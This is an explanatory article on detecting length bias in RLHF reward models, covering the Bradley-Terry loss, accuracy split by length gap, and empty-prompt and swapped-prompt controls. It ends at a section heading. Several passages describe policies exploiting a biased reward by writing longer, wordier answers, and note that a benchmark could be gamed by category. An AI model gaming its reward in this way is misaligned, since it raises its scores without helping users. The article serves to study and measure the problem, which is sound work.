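# Detecting length bias in reward models with empty-prompt, random-prompt and shuffled-token controls

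## Reward models, preference pairs and length bias

A reward model takes a user's prompt and a language model's response and returns one number, meant to track how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and because people cannot grade the huge number of responses a language model produces during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

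The preferences come as preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, the one a labeller preferred (the chosen response) and the other (the rejected response). Labellers compare responses instead of grading them because comparisons are often easier and more reliable than marks on a scale (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Most reward models are converted language models. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and its last layer normally predicts the next token. The builders of a reward model replace that layer with a small one that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. A response's length is its number of tokens, though some studies count characters or words.

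### How the score steers a language model

The simplest use of the score is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first one. This selection does not change the language model.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of "policy", writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Most developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from its starting point (the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the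 standard formula for the policy that this training aims at:

new probability of y given x ∝ old probability of y given x × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The exponential magnifies small differences in reward. If β = 0.1 and the old model found two responses equally likely, but the reward model gives the longer one an extra half point for its length, then the optimal new policy is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to produce the longer response as the shorter one. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a small, consistent error in the reward can still change behaviour a lot.

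### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To learn scores from comparisons, a developer needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one. Then

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference inside the brackets is the margin: the reward of one response minus the reward of the other, under the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

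loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the margin is 0.8, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the margin, so a reward of 1.2 means little by itself.

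Developers usually report a reward model's quality as its accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin between the two scores, and random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and logistic regression will use any feature that helps to separate the two classes. Suppose we split the reward into a part that depends on the prompt alone, a part that depends on the response alone, and a part that depends on how well the response fits the prompt. The first part cancels out of the reward difference because the chosen and rejected responses share the same prompt. The other two remain, and the loss does not distinguish between them. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by using features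 of the response that have nothing to do with the question, such as bold type, exclamation marks or length.

A reward model can lower its training loss using response length alone. In a toy example, the model sees only length, and the two responses in each training pair always differ by 100 tokens, with the longer one chosen in seven pairs out of ten. A model that scores every response equally has a loss of 0.693. The length-only model does best by scoring the longer response 0.85 higher, which gives that response a predicted probability of 0.7 of being chosen and reduces the loss to 0.611.

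Training can then partly preserve such a shortcut. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* explains that each pair affects the reward model with a weight of 1 − sigmoid(margin), which is 0.31 at a margin of 0.8 and under 0.05 at a margin of 3. So once length alone has produced a wide margin in the right direction, the model learns little more from that pair about what made the answer good. Pairs in which the shorter response won counteract this, because they get a large weight as long as the model gets them wrong. The net effect depends on the data, and more data of the same kind may not help. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions explain the same set of preferences, however large, so an irrelevant feature can be impossible to tell from a relevant one.

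### Length bias, and good reasons to prefer a longer response

Length bias is a preference for longer responses that is not explained by their content. Suppose someone asks how to reset a router, and a 40-token answer says to hold the button for ten seconds. A 90-token answer adds that the reset will erase the Wi-Fi password, so a labeller has a good reason to prefer it. Another 90-token answer instead repeats the question, wishes the user luck and offers further help. A reward model that scores this answer above the 40-token one because it is longer has a length bias. The same bias would go unnoticed in a comparison of the first two answers, because it would lead to the right choice.

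Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split response quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in a response, which tends to grow with length. They used GPT-4 to compare pairs of responses directly. Asking for more detailed responses raised the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it. But repeating the same answer three times, which adds length without information, pushed the win rate below the original's 50%. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through information. The repetition test is somewhat imprecise, because a tripled answer also looks broken, and a judge that favours length could still mark it down for that. A reward model that outputs a single score may also behave differently from a language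 model acting as judge, but the distinction between desirability and information mass is still the right one to use for reward models.

Papers define length bias in slightly different ways. *BiasReducer* (2026) also counts a preference for shorter responses as length bias if quality does not explain it, and uses a separate term, verbosity bias, for a preference for needless detail or repetition. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as giving long responses high scores regardless of their helpfulness, and measures length in characters. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful definition. It says length should not affect the reward when the correctness of the answer stays the same, so that wordiness alone never leads the model to prefer a wrong answer. It does not require the model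 to be neutral about length in other cases.

Length is sometimes part of what the user wants. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with prompts that set a length limit, where a response of the wrong length is a worse response. Lambert adds that people's preferences do correlate with longer and more structured answers. A reward model that ignored length altogether would misjudge both cases.

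### What researchers found in 2023

Papers going back to 2020 had reported that responses grow longer under RLHF, and mostly attributed this to the reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced it to the reward model. They trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs: WebGPT (general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions from StackExchange, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (conversations, with artificially generated labels). Then they had a language model write eight responses to each prompt and measured the linear correlation between reward and length.

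They also trained policies against these reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and grouped the responses from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide. If training had improved the responses in ways unrelated to length, the reward should have risen within the bins. Finally, they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length and trained policies on that.

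| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain found inside length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untrained policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the untrained policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

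On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from moving to longer responses, and only 2% came from higher reward at a given length. The 2% is imprecise because few responses from before and after training fell into the same length bins. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%, still small.

The last two rows are more surprising, because a reward based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. The win rates come from simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may be biased towards long answers. That bias cannot fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight responses on WebGPT gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty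 kept the text sensible and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

They looked for the cause of the length bias in how the reward models were trained. On most pairs the margin stayed close to zero, so the models had learned little from them. The pairs with wide margins were mostly ones where the longer response had won, and when a model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher. Balancing the lengths in the training data did not reliably remove the bias. On RLCD, the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

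Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, reached a similar view from other data. They scored 4,000 responses with a reward model that they had trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preference pairs, and the scores rose with length. They treat length as a confounder, associated with both the content of the responses and the labels. They warn that if the shortcut works in the training data, it will also work in a held-out test set from the same source, so the reward model can reach near-perfect accuracy there without having learned what people want. In the test set of Cai and colleagues, for example, the longer response was chosen in 59.78% of pairs.

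### When a policy trains against a biased reward

The problem appears once a policy is trained to maximize the reward. Lambert uses the term over-optimization for the general pattern in which the reward keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls. One of his examples is wordy, confident answers that don't help anyone. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports length inflation in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose average response on the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under GRPO, a widely used successor to PPO. With a modified reward, the same model reached comparable or better results at 1,178 tokens, so the extra length had improved the results very little.

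Subtracting a penalty for every token can have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a small Llama model, the responses got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice results held steady. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. Reward models can also overcorrect for length. Fein and colleagues tested five in 2026 and found a length-related bias in every one, but the direction varied. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several of the newest, whose makers had selected the training data to avoid that preference, gave lower scores to correct answers for being wordy.

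Correcting for length without first measuring its effect is therefore risky, and the 2023 measurements do not quite show whether a reward model picks a longer response because of its length. Reward would correlate with length if the model only counted tokens, but also if it judged content well on data where the fuller answers are better. Accuracy does not distinguish these cases either, because in both the model chooses the longer response and is often right.

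## How much accuracy a length rule can earn

The length rule always picks the longer response. Its accuracy on a test set is the share of pairs in which the labellers also chose the longer response. Its accuracy is 59.78% on the test set of Cai and colleagues.

The six reward models they trained did not do much better than the length rule. Three beat it, with accuracies of 63.86%, 63.04% and 62.77%, and three fell short of it, with 57.88%, 57.07% and 56.25%. The larger models had no advantage here. The most accurate model had 1.5 billion parameters and the least accurate had 8 billion.

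Part of the reason is that the pairs are hard to judge. Cai and colleagues used OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people ranked several responses to the same prompt, and paired the top response with the runner-up. Even a careful judge would often disagree with the labels on such pairs. The test set also seems small. All the percentages above are consistent with a total of 368 pairs, which would give each accuracy a standard error of about 2.6 points. The best model got 15 more pairs right than the length rule and the worst got 13 fewer, so the order of the six models means little.

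More test pairs would not solve the underlying problem, which is that accuracy averages over two kinds of pairs. Write p for the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer, a for a judge's accuracy on those pairs, and b for its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The length rule always picks the longer response, so its accuracy is a = 100% on pairs where the longer response is preferred and b = 0% on pairs where the shorter one is. When the longer response is preferred in a fraction p = 0.5978 of pairs, the rule scores 59.78% overall. A judge that is right 59.78% of the time whichever response is longer gets the same score, but reporting a and b separately shows the difference.

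### Accuracy by length gap

For three of the six models, Cai and colleagues also sorted the pairs by the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one. The second column below shows the score the length rule would get, and the last column gives the group sizes that fit the published percentages.

| Chosen minus rejected length | Length rule | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Pairs (inferred) |
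|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 or less | 0% | 9.10% | 18.19% | 18.19% | 33 |
| −100 to −50 | 0% | 6.06% | 15.16% | 9.10% | 33 |
| −50 to 0 | 0% | 38.96% | 29.87% | 40.26% | 77 |
| 0 to 50 | 100% | 84.40% | 81.65% | 67.89% | 109 |
| 50 to 100 | 100% | 89.79% | 91.84% | 79.59% | 49 |
| 100 or more | 100% | 95.52% | 88.46% | 88.06% | 67 |

Cai and colleagues do not state the unit of length in this breakdown. Elsewhere in the paper they take word limits directly from response lengths, so the unit is probably words.

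All three models are much closer to the length rule than to a judge that ignores length, which would have about the same accuracy in every group if length were unrelated to quality. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct agreed with the labellers in 3 of 33 pairs when the chosen response was at least 100 words shorter, and in 64 of 67 when it was at least 100 words longer. Most of the change happens around zero, where accuracy jumps from 38.96% when the chosen response is slightly shorter to 84.40% when it is slightly longer. The small dips at the top and bottom of the columns amount to one to three pairs and are probably noise.

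The inferred counts also show how often a model was right when it went against the length rule. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct picked the longer response in about 84% of all pairs, while the labellers did so in 60%. It picked the shorter one in about 60 pairs and was right in 35 of them, or 58%. Picking the shorter response in random pairs would be right about 40% of the time, so this model did learn something from the text besides length. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right in 52% of the pairs where it picked the shorter response. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the shorter response more often, in about 93 pairs, but was right in only 43% of them, barely above the 40% expected from random pairs.

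These counts are approximate. The groups combine to give overall accuracies of 63.9%, 61.7% and 57.6%, while the paper's main results for the same three models are 62.77%, 63.04% and 57.88%. One set of figures may come from a different run or contain small errors, but the differences are too small to affect the pattern.

### Splitting the test set in two

With fewer pairs or less time, a researcher can skip the bins and report only a and b. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, using about 5,000 test pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and measuring length in tokens. The chosen response is longer in 58% of these pairs. They trained standard reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B and compared them with versions from which they had tried to remove the length bias.

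| | All pairs | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 58% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.14% | 80.72% | 56.88% | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, debiased | 69.75% | 73.60% | 65.70% | 7.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.42% | 80.86% | 47.63% | 33.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, debiased | 67.34% | 69.07% | 66.38% | 2.7 |

The standard models beat the length rule by 8 to 12 points overall, but the standard Gemma model is right slightly less than half the time when the rejected response is longer. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect this problem. The difference in accuracy between the two halves is smaller than in the OpenAssistant experiment, where it is 64, 62 and 48 points for the three models, based on inferred counts. That may be because Zhao and colleagues had 30,000 training pairs and Cai and colleagues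 only about 2,300, though the data and the base models differ too.

The debiased versions are better evidence that accuracy can't reveal length bias. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone, then trained the reward model further with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the network's predictions. This cut the difference between the halves by two thirds for Qwen and by more than nine tenths for Gemma. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point, falling for one model and rising for the other.

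The change did matter when the Qwen reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses. The debiased reward model chose shorter responses, averaging 125 tokens instead of 148, and GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's answers 76.39% of the time, compared with 73.84% for the original reward model's choices. A developer going by test-set accuracy would have picked the original reward model, which scored 70.14% to the debiased one's 69.75%.

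### Which way benchmarks lean

The length rule does well on both of these test sets because labellers tended to choose the longer response. Other test sets lean the other way. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, did both at once. Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, counted how often its labels favour the longer response in each category:

| Category | Longer response preferred | Better of "always longer" and "always shorter" |
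|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Math | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| Coding | 35.7% | 64.3% |
| Safety | 41.9% | 58.1% |

The last column follows from the first if no two responses are equally long. A preference for longer responses would help a reward model in Chat and hurt it badly in Math, and the average over the benchmark would hide both effects. Vu and colleagues warn that someone could game the benchmark by picking longer or shorter responses according to the category. A judge that did this would average about 72% if Math and Coding were counted as one category, as they are on the leaderboard, and had equal weight within it. In Vu and colleagues' paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which read the responses, averaged 64.5%.

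The word "sorry" was another such cue in RewardBench. Vu and colleagues found it nearly 23% more often in the preferred Safety responses than in the others. A reward model could therefore score well in Safety by rewarding apologies, and a breakdown by length would not necessarily reveal this.

RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, gives each prompt one correct response and three incorrect ones (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, 2026). Random guessing therefore scores 25% instead of 50%, and the length rule scores the share of prompts whose correct response is the longest of the four. Length can still be a cue in individual items. In one Safety item from the audit, the correct answer is a detailed copycat recipe for a McDonald's sauce, with tips and variations, and a rejected answer is a shorter recipe for much the same thing. One item doesn't show how often this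 happens across the benchmark, so it would help to report the length rule's score alongside any RewardBench 2 score.

*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) also compares one good response with three worse ones, and here the good responses tend to be longer. Most responses of both kinds are between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, but short ones are noticeably more common among the rejected. The paper argues that this need not be a verbosity bias. Many of the chosen responses come from large proprietary models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models, so the better models may simply have produced longer responses.

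*VideoRewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on questions about videos, is close to balanced in length. Across its 1,563 pairs, the chosen responses average 102.9 words and the rejected ones 104.6. The length rule can still score well when the averages are equal. For example, if the chosen response is 10 words longer in nine pairs and 90 words shorter in the tenth, the averages match but the rule scores 90%. This is largely not a problem for *VideoRewardBench*, because its differences in length, relative to the chosen response, form a bell shape centred on zero.

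Human preference data can also be nearly balanced in length without deliberate balancing. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a dataset in which chosen responses are only slightly longer on average than rejected ones, and length alone separates the two poorly. On data like this, the length rule is a weak baseline, and a biased reward model would lose accuracy by following it. The same reward model could therefore look good on one test set and mediocre on another, even though its ability to judge content hasn't changed.

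### How strongly recent rewards track length

Another approach is to measure, without using the labels, how closely a reward model's scores follow length. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) report this in *PiKa* for a dataset of expert-level prompts. They generated five responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model, by default Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped the RewardBench leaderboard. They kept the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

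Across 5,000 prompts, reward correlated with length in characters at 0.31. The longest candidate won for 30.8% of prompts. Chosen responses averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5% more than the 4,969 for rejected ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions.

That conclusion seems right, but the effect is not negligible. If length and reward were unrelated, the longest of five candidates would win 20% of the time. It won about one and a half times as often, and with 5,000 prompts that difference is too large to be due to chance. The win rate is also consistent with the correlation of 0.31. If length and reward were normally distributed with that correlation within every prompt, the longest candidate would win about 32% of the time.

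A correlation of 0.31 is well below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023. There has probably been some progress, but the two experiments differ in several ways that affect the number. The *PiKa* candidates all came from one model with only mild randomness, which tends to keep their lengths similar and leaves less variation in length to correlate with the reward. They are also very long, about 1,300 tokens. In the reward models of Zhao and colleagues, the score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. If the Skywork model behaves similarly, responses of 1,300 tokens would show a weak correlation even if the model strongly prefers longer responses among short ones.

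Pooling responses from many prompts can also produce a misleading correlation. Suppose one prompt asks for a haiku and another for an essay, and the reward model scores every essay above every haiku. Length and reward will then correlate strongly across the pool, even if length makes no difference among the haikus or among the essays. A reward model only has to compare responses to the same prompt, so this correlation would not affect which response scores higher. Fein and colleagues similarly note that a length correction that removes the pooled correlation may not work in best-of-n selection, where all candidates answer one prompt. The 30.8% is therefore more informative than the 0.31, because it compares responses within each prompt.

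The kind of task also matters. Fein and colleagues tested five models, including the same Skywork model, and found that the newer ones tended to penalise wordiness on school mathematics. A correlation measured on one set of prompts therefore does not establish how a reward model treats length in general.

### When length travels with quality

The breakdowns by length share the weakness of the 2023 correlations: a judge that never looked at length could produce the same pattern.

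Suppose a judge counts the correct facts in each response and picks the one with more. In 60 of 100 pairs, the labellers chose the longer response, usually because it contained more facts, and the judge agrees in 54 (90%). In the other 40, they chose the shorter response, often because it was clearer or had a better tone despite containing fewer facts, and the judge agrees in only 12 (30%). The 60-point difference in agreement is about what the inferred counts give for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, but this judge's flaw is that it undervalues clarity, not that it favours length. Sorting the pairs by length gap would not distinguish the two flaws, because a response that is 100 words longer will usually contain more extra facts than one that is 20 words longer.

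Zhao and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Nobody knows how large the difference between the halves would be for a reward model that judged content perfectly, so the 2.7-point difference in their table is not necessarily better than the 33.2-point one.

Length and quality can be almost impossible to separate. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares ways of collecting human judgements of quality, using responses generated to differ in quality. The response designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the length rule would pick it nearly every time. The human judges picked it in only 66.9%.

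To find out how much length had influenced those judges, the researchers regenerated responses so that the better one was now the shorter, and asked returning judges to compare the pairs again. They analysed the results with a simple model in which quality adds q points to the better response's win rate and length adds l points to the longer one's:

win rate before = 50 + q + l

win rate after = 50 + q − l

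Half the drop between the two rates is then due to length. For example, if the rate fell from 66.9% to 56.9%, length would account for 5 points and quality for 11.9. The model assumes that regenerating a response changes its length and nothing else that matters to a judge. *JudgmentBench* cautions that this may not hold, because a longer response may contain more useful analysis and selecting responses for their word count may change their quality in other ways.

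## Blanking or swapping the prompt

People often prefer a longer response because it answers more of the question. Removing the question removes most of that reason but leaves the response lengths unchanged. Cai and colleagues tested their reward models this way. They made two altered copies of the test set, keeping all responses and labels the same. The empty-prompt set replaces every prompt with the same placeholder, and the random-prompt set replaces each prompt with one from another pair.

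The reward model then scores both responses again. If e is the placeholder and x′ is the prompt of another pair, the three margins are

original: r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

empty prompt: r(e, y_w) − r(e, y_l)

random prompt: r(x′, y_w) − r(x′, y_l)

Accuracy is still the share of pairs with a positive margin. Suppose the original prompt asks how to reset a router, and the random-prompt set replaces it with a request for cat names. Neither response helps with naming a cat, so a judge that scores only how well a response fits its prompt should have margins close to zero and an accuracy around 50%. The length rule doesn't use the prompt, so its choices stay the same. It scores 59.78% on all three versions of the test set of Cai and colleagues.

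Accuracy on a control set measures how well the reward model predicts the labels from the responses alone. It doesn't measure how good the reward model is, because the labellers judged the responses as answers to the original prompts.

A preference that shows up on a control set may not have decided the original choice. Suppose a reward model adds up two scores, one for the response itself and one for its fit to the prompt. The longer response gets 0.6 for itself and 0.1 for fit, and the shorter one gets 0.2 and 0.9. With the real prompt, the shorter response wins by 1.1 to 0.7. With a swapped prompt, both responses lose their points for fit, and the longer one wins by 0.6 to 0.2. The score for the response itself favors the longer response whatever the prompt is, but it didn't decide the choice when the real prompt was present. Accuracy also counts a margin of 0.01 the same as a margin of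 2, so it can stay the same even when the margins have shrunk almost to zero. The average size of the margins is therefore worth reporting too.

The method comes from partial-input baselines in natural language inference, where a program decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 researchers trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone and found that they still beat guessing, which meant that the hypotheses contained clues to the labels. Cao, Pan and colleagues similarly report in *Does Question Really Matter?* that many language models score well above chance on multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. Training a new model on partial input tests the dataset, while blanking the input of a finished model tests that model. A researcher could do both for reward models, and a model trained on responses alone would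 show roughly how many labels can be guessed without the prompts.

### Results on the OpenAssistant data

Cai and colleagues used the first turn of the English conversations in OpenAssistant. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. Of the rest, they used 30% for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a language model to answer like an assistant, and 70% to train the reward models. If the test set has 368 pairs, as the percentages suggest, they used about 990 pairs for fine-tuning and 2,320 for the reward models.

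The six reward models came from Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version and an instruct version. The base versions went through the fine-tuning before reward model training. The instruct versions skipped the fine-tuning because they could already answer as assistants.

Across six models and two control sets, ten of the twelve accuracies exceeded 60%. Five of the six models were more accurate without the prompt than with it. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, for example, scored 62.77% with the prompt and 65.22% without it.

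These results are not strong evidence that prompts make the models worse. The rise from 62.77% to 65.22% is a difference of nine pairs, from 231 to 240. The models kept the same choice in over 85% of pairs, so at most about 55 choices changed. If 55 did, 32 changes were for the better and 23 for the worse, and 55 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than a quarter of the time. Rises in five of the six models are also weak evidence, because six coin tosses would give five or more heads 11% of the time, and the models are not independent, since they share training and test pairs.

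The more reliable finding is that accuracy did not fall towards 50%. Falling to 50% would have meant 47 fewer correct pairs for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, but it gained nine. The three models that scored below the length rule with the real prompts got about 207, 210 and 213 pairs right, short of the 221 needed to exceed 60%. Only two of the twelve control accuracies failed to exceed 60%, so at least four of these models' six control accuracies were higher than their accuracy with the real prompts. The real prompts seem to have helped these models very little, if at all.

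One reason may be the training data. Both responses in an OpenAssistant pair are attempts to answer the same prompt, so few pairs contrast an on-topic response with an off-topic one. Training on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss therefore does little to teach a reward model to check whether a response is on topic. With only about 2,300 pairs, it may be easier for the model to learn what preferred responses tend to look like than how each one relates to its prompt.

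But the accuracies do not show that the models were choosing by length. Choosing by length alone would get 220 pairs right on each set. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct got 240 right on the empty-prompt set, so it must also have used something else in the responses, such as fluency or tone. A person who saw the pairs without the prompts would probably beat 50% too, because some responses are worse than others whatever the prompt. Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy a person would lose without the prompts, which would be a more realistic comparison than 50%.

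The version of the paper that Cai and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 reports similar results, with control accuracies around 60%. The new experiments test their method for reducing length bias against more alternatives, including R-DA for reward models and SimPO and Dr.DPO for training policies, and on two more language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B.

### Reward against length

Cai and colleagues plotted the reward of each response against its length on the original, empty-prompt and random-prompt sets. They show the plots for two models, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the rewards rescaled to a common range. On all three sets, the reward rises roughly linearly with length.

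The plots for the control sets are better evidence of length bias than the plot for the original set. With real prompts, a longer response may score higher because it covers more of what the user asked. That explanation mostly fails when the prompt is a placeholder or an unrelated question. The control sets also remove part of the problem with pooling responses from many prompts, because all responses in the empty-prompt set have the same prompt, and each pair in the random-prompt set gets its prompt at random.

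Part of the pooling problem remains because the responses still come from different conversations and differ in much more than length. Plotting each pair's margin against the length difference between its two responses would avoid this, since both were written for the same request. Even then, longer responses could win because of something correlated with length rather than length itself.

### What to use as an empty prompt

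Cai and colleagues use the literal text "empty prompt" as their empty prompt. A reward model could treat these words as a message from a user who pasted the wrong thing, and so favor a response that asks for clarification. Such responses are probably rare in OpenAssistant, but any odd effect of a single placeholder applies to every pair, so a larger test set will not average it out.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied how well reward models pick good responses from a pool that covers many prompts. As part of this, they scored responses under three fixed replacements for the prompt: "Please respond.", "Write something." and an empty prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for mathematics and removed the question, so the model read only the solution.

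| Replacement | Used by | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The words "empty prompt" | Cai and colleagues | The model may treat them as a request |
| A prompt with no text | Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | The model has probably never seen one in training |
| "Please respond." or "Write something." | Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | Almost any text complies, so preferring the fuller response is reasonable |
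| No question, only the response | Xu and colleagues | The format of the input may change as well |

Most reward models process conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, with markers where each turn begins and ends. A researcher can leave the user's turn blank or delete it along with its markers. Leaving it blank is usually cleaner. Deleting the markers also changes the layout, so if the model's choices change, it is hard to tell whether the missing question or the unfamiliar layout was responsible. The markers at the end of the response need particular care because a reward model typically computes its score there.

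Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that replacing the real task with a fixed instruction may give the model input unlike what it was trained on. Their results also show that this replacement can have a large effect that pairwise accuracy would miss. On HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, they averaged the model's scores and the human ratings over the responses to each prompt. Across prompts, the two averages correlated at 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the model. Under a fixed instruction, the correlation dropped to between −0.03 and 0.15. So these models do use the prompt, at least to set the general level of their scores. That level cancels out of the margin between two responses to the same prompt, so it cannot change which one scores higher.

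No single placeholder is clearly right. Testing three or four takes little compute, because the reward model only has to score the same responses again. If the accuracy is 65% under one and 53% under another, the placeholder is affecting the result, and a researcher should report both figures.

### How to swap prompts

Swapping prompts avoids the placeholder problem, but both responses in a pair must get the same new prompt. Otherwise, the part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone no longer cancels out of the margin, and the reward model may appear to prefer a response just because its new prompt raises every score.

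Swapping should give every pair a different prompt. If a researcher shuffles the list of prompts, one prompt on average ends up back where it started, however long the list is. Cai and colleagues prevent this by requiring the new prompt to come from a different pair, but a pair can still receive an identical prompt if the dataset contains duplicates. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found only 509 different prompts among the 519 in HelpSteer2's validation set, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Comparing the text of the prompts is therefore safer than comparing their positions in the list.

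The new prompt should also come from another topic. If a question about resetting a router is replaced with one about restarting a modem, the better of the two answers is probably still better, and a model that uses the prompt properly would be right to make the same choice. In a collection with many programming questions, random swaps will produce a fair number of these near matches, which a researcher can filter out by measuring how similar the old and new prompts are. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead used similarity to select near matches. Besides four random prompts for each response, they tried the four most similar ones, judged by shared words or by sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and left out prompts from the same conversation. Comparing the two conditions shows whether a model responds to the exact request or only to the general subject.

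They also tried random prompts within 10% of the original prompt's word count. Matching the length matters in a test of length bias because a swap can otherwise change the total length of the input. It can also truncate the responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut their inputs off after 4,096 tokens, which is common practice. The response comes at the end, so a very long new prompt could cut off the last part of the longer response and leave the shorter one whole.

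Accuracy varies slightly from one random assignment of prompts to another. Suppose the reward model makes the same choice under any prompt in 85% of 368 pairs, and in the remaining 55 a random prompt is equally likely to make it choose either response. Accuracy will then vary between assignments with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Averaging over four assignments halves this. It doesn't reduce the larger uncertainty of 2.6 points that comes from having only 368 pairs, but it takes almost no extra work and also shows which pairs keep the same winner under every prompt.

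Some researchers instead measure how much a response's score falls under a wrong prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report this penalty in standard deviations of the original scores. The penalty shows whether a reward model detects the mismatch, but not whether the prompt affects the choice between two responses. If the wrong prompt lowers both scores by five points, the penalty is large but the margin between them doesn't change. A large penalty also doesn't reliably indicate a good reward model. In a comparison of nine models, the one with the largest penalty was not the best at selecting helpful responses from the pool.

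### When a blank and a swap give different results

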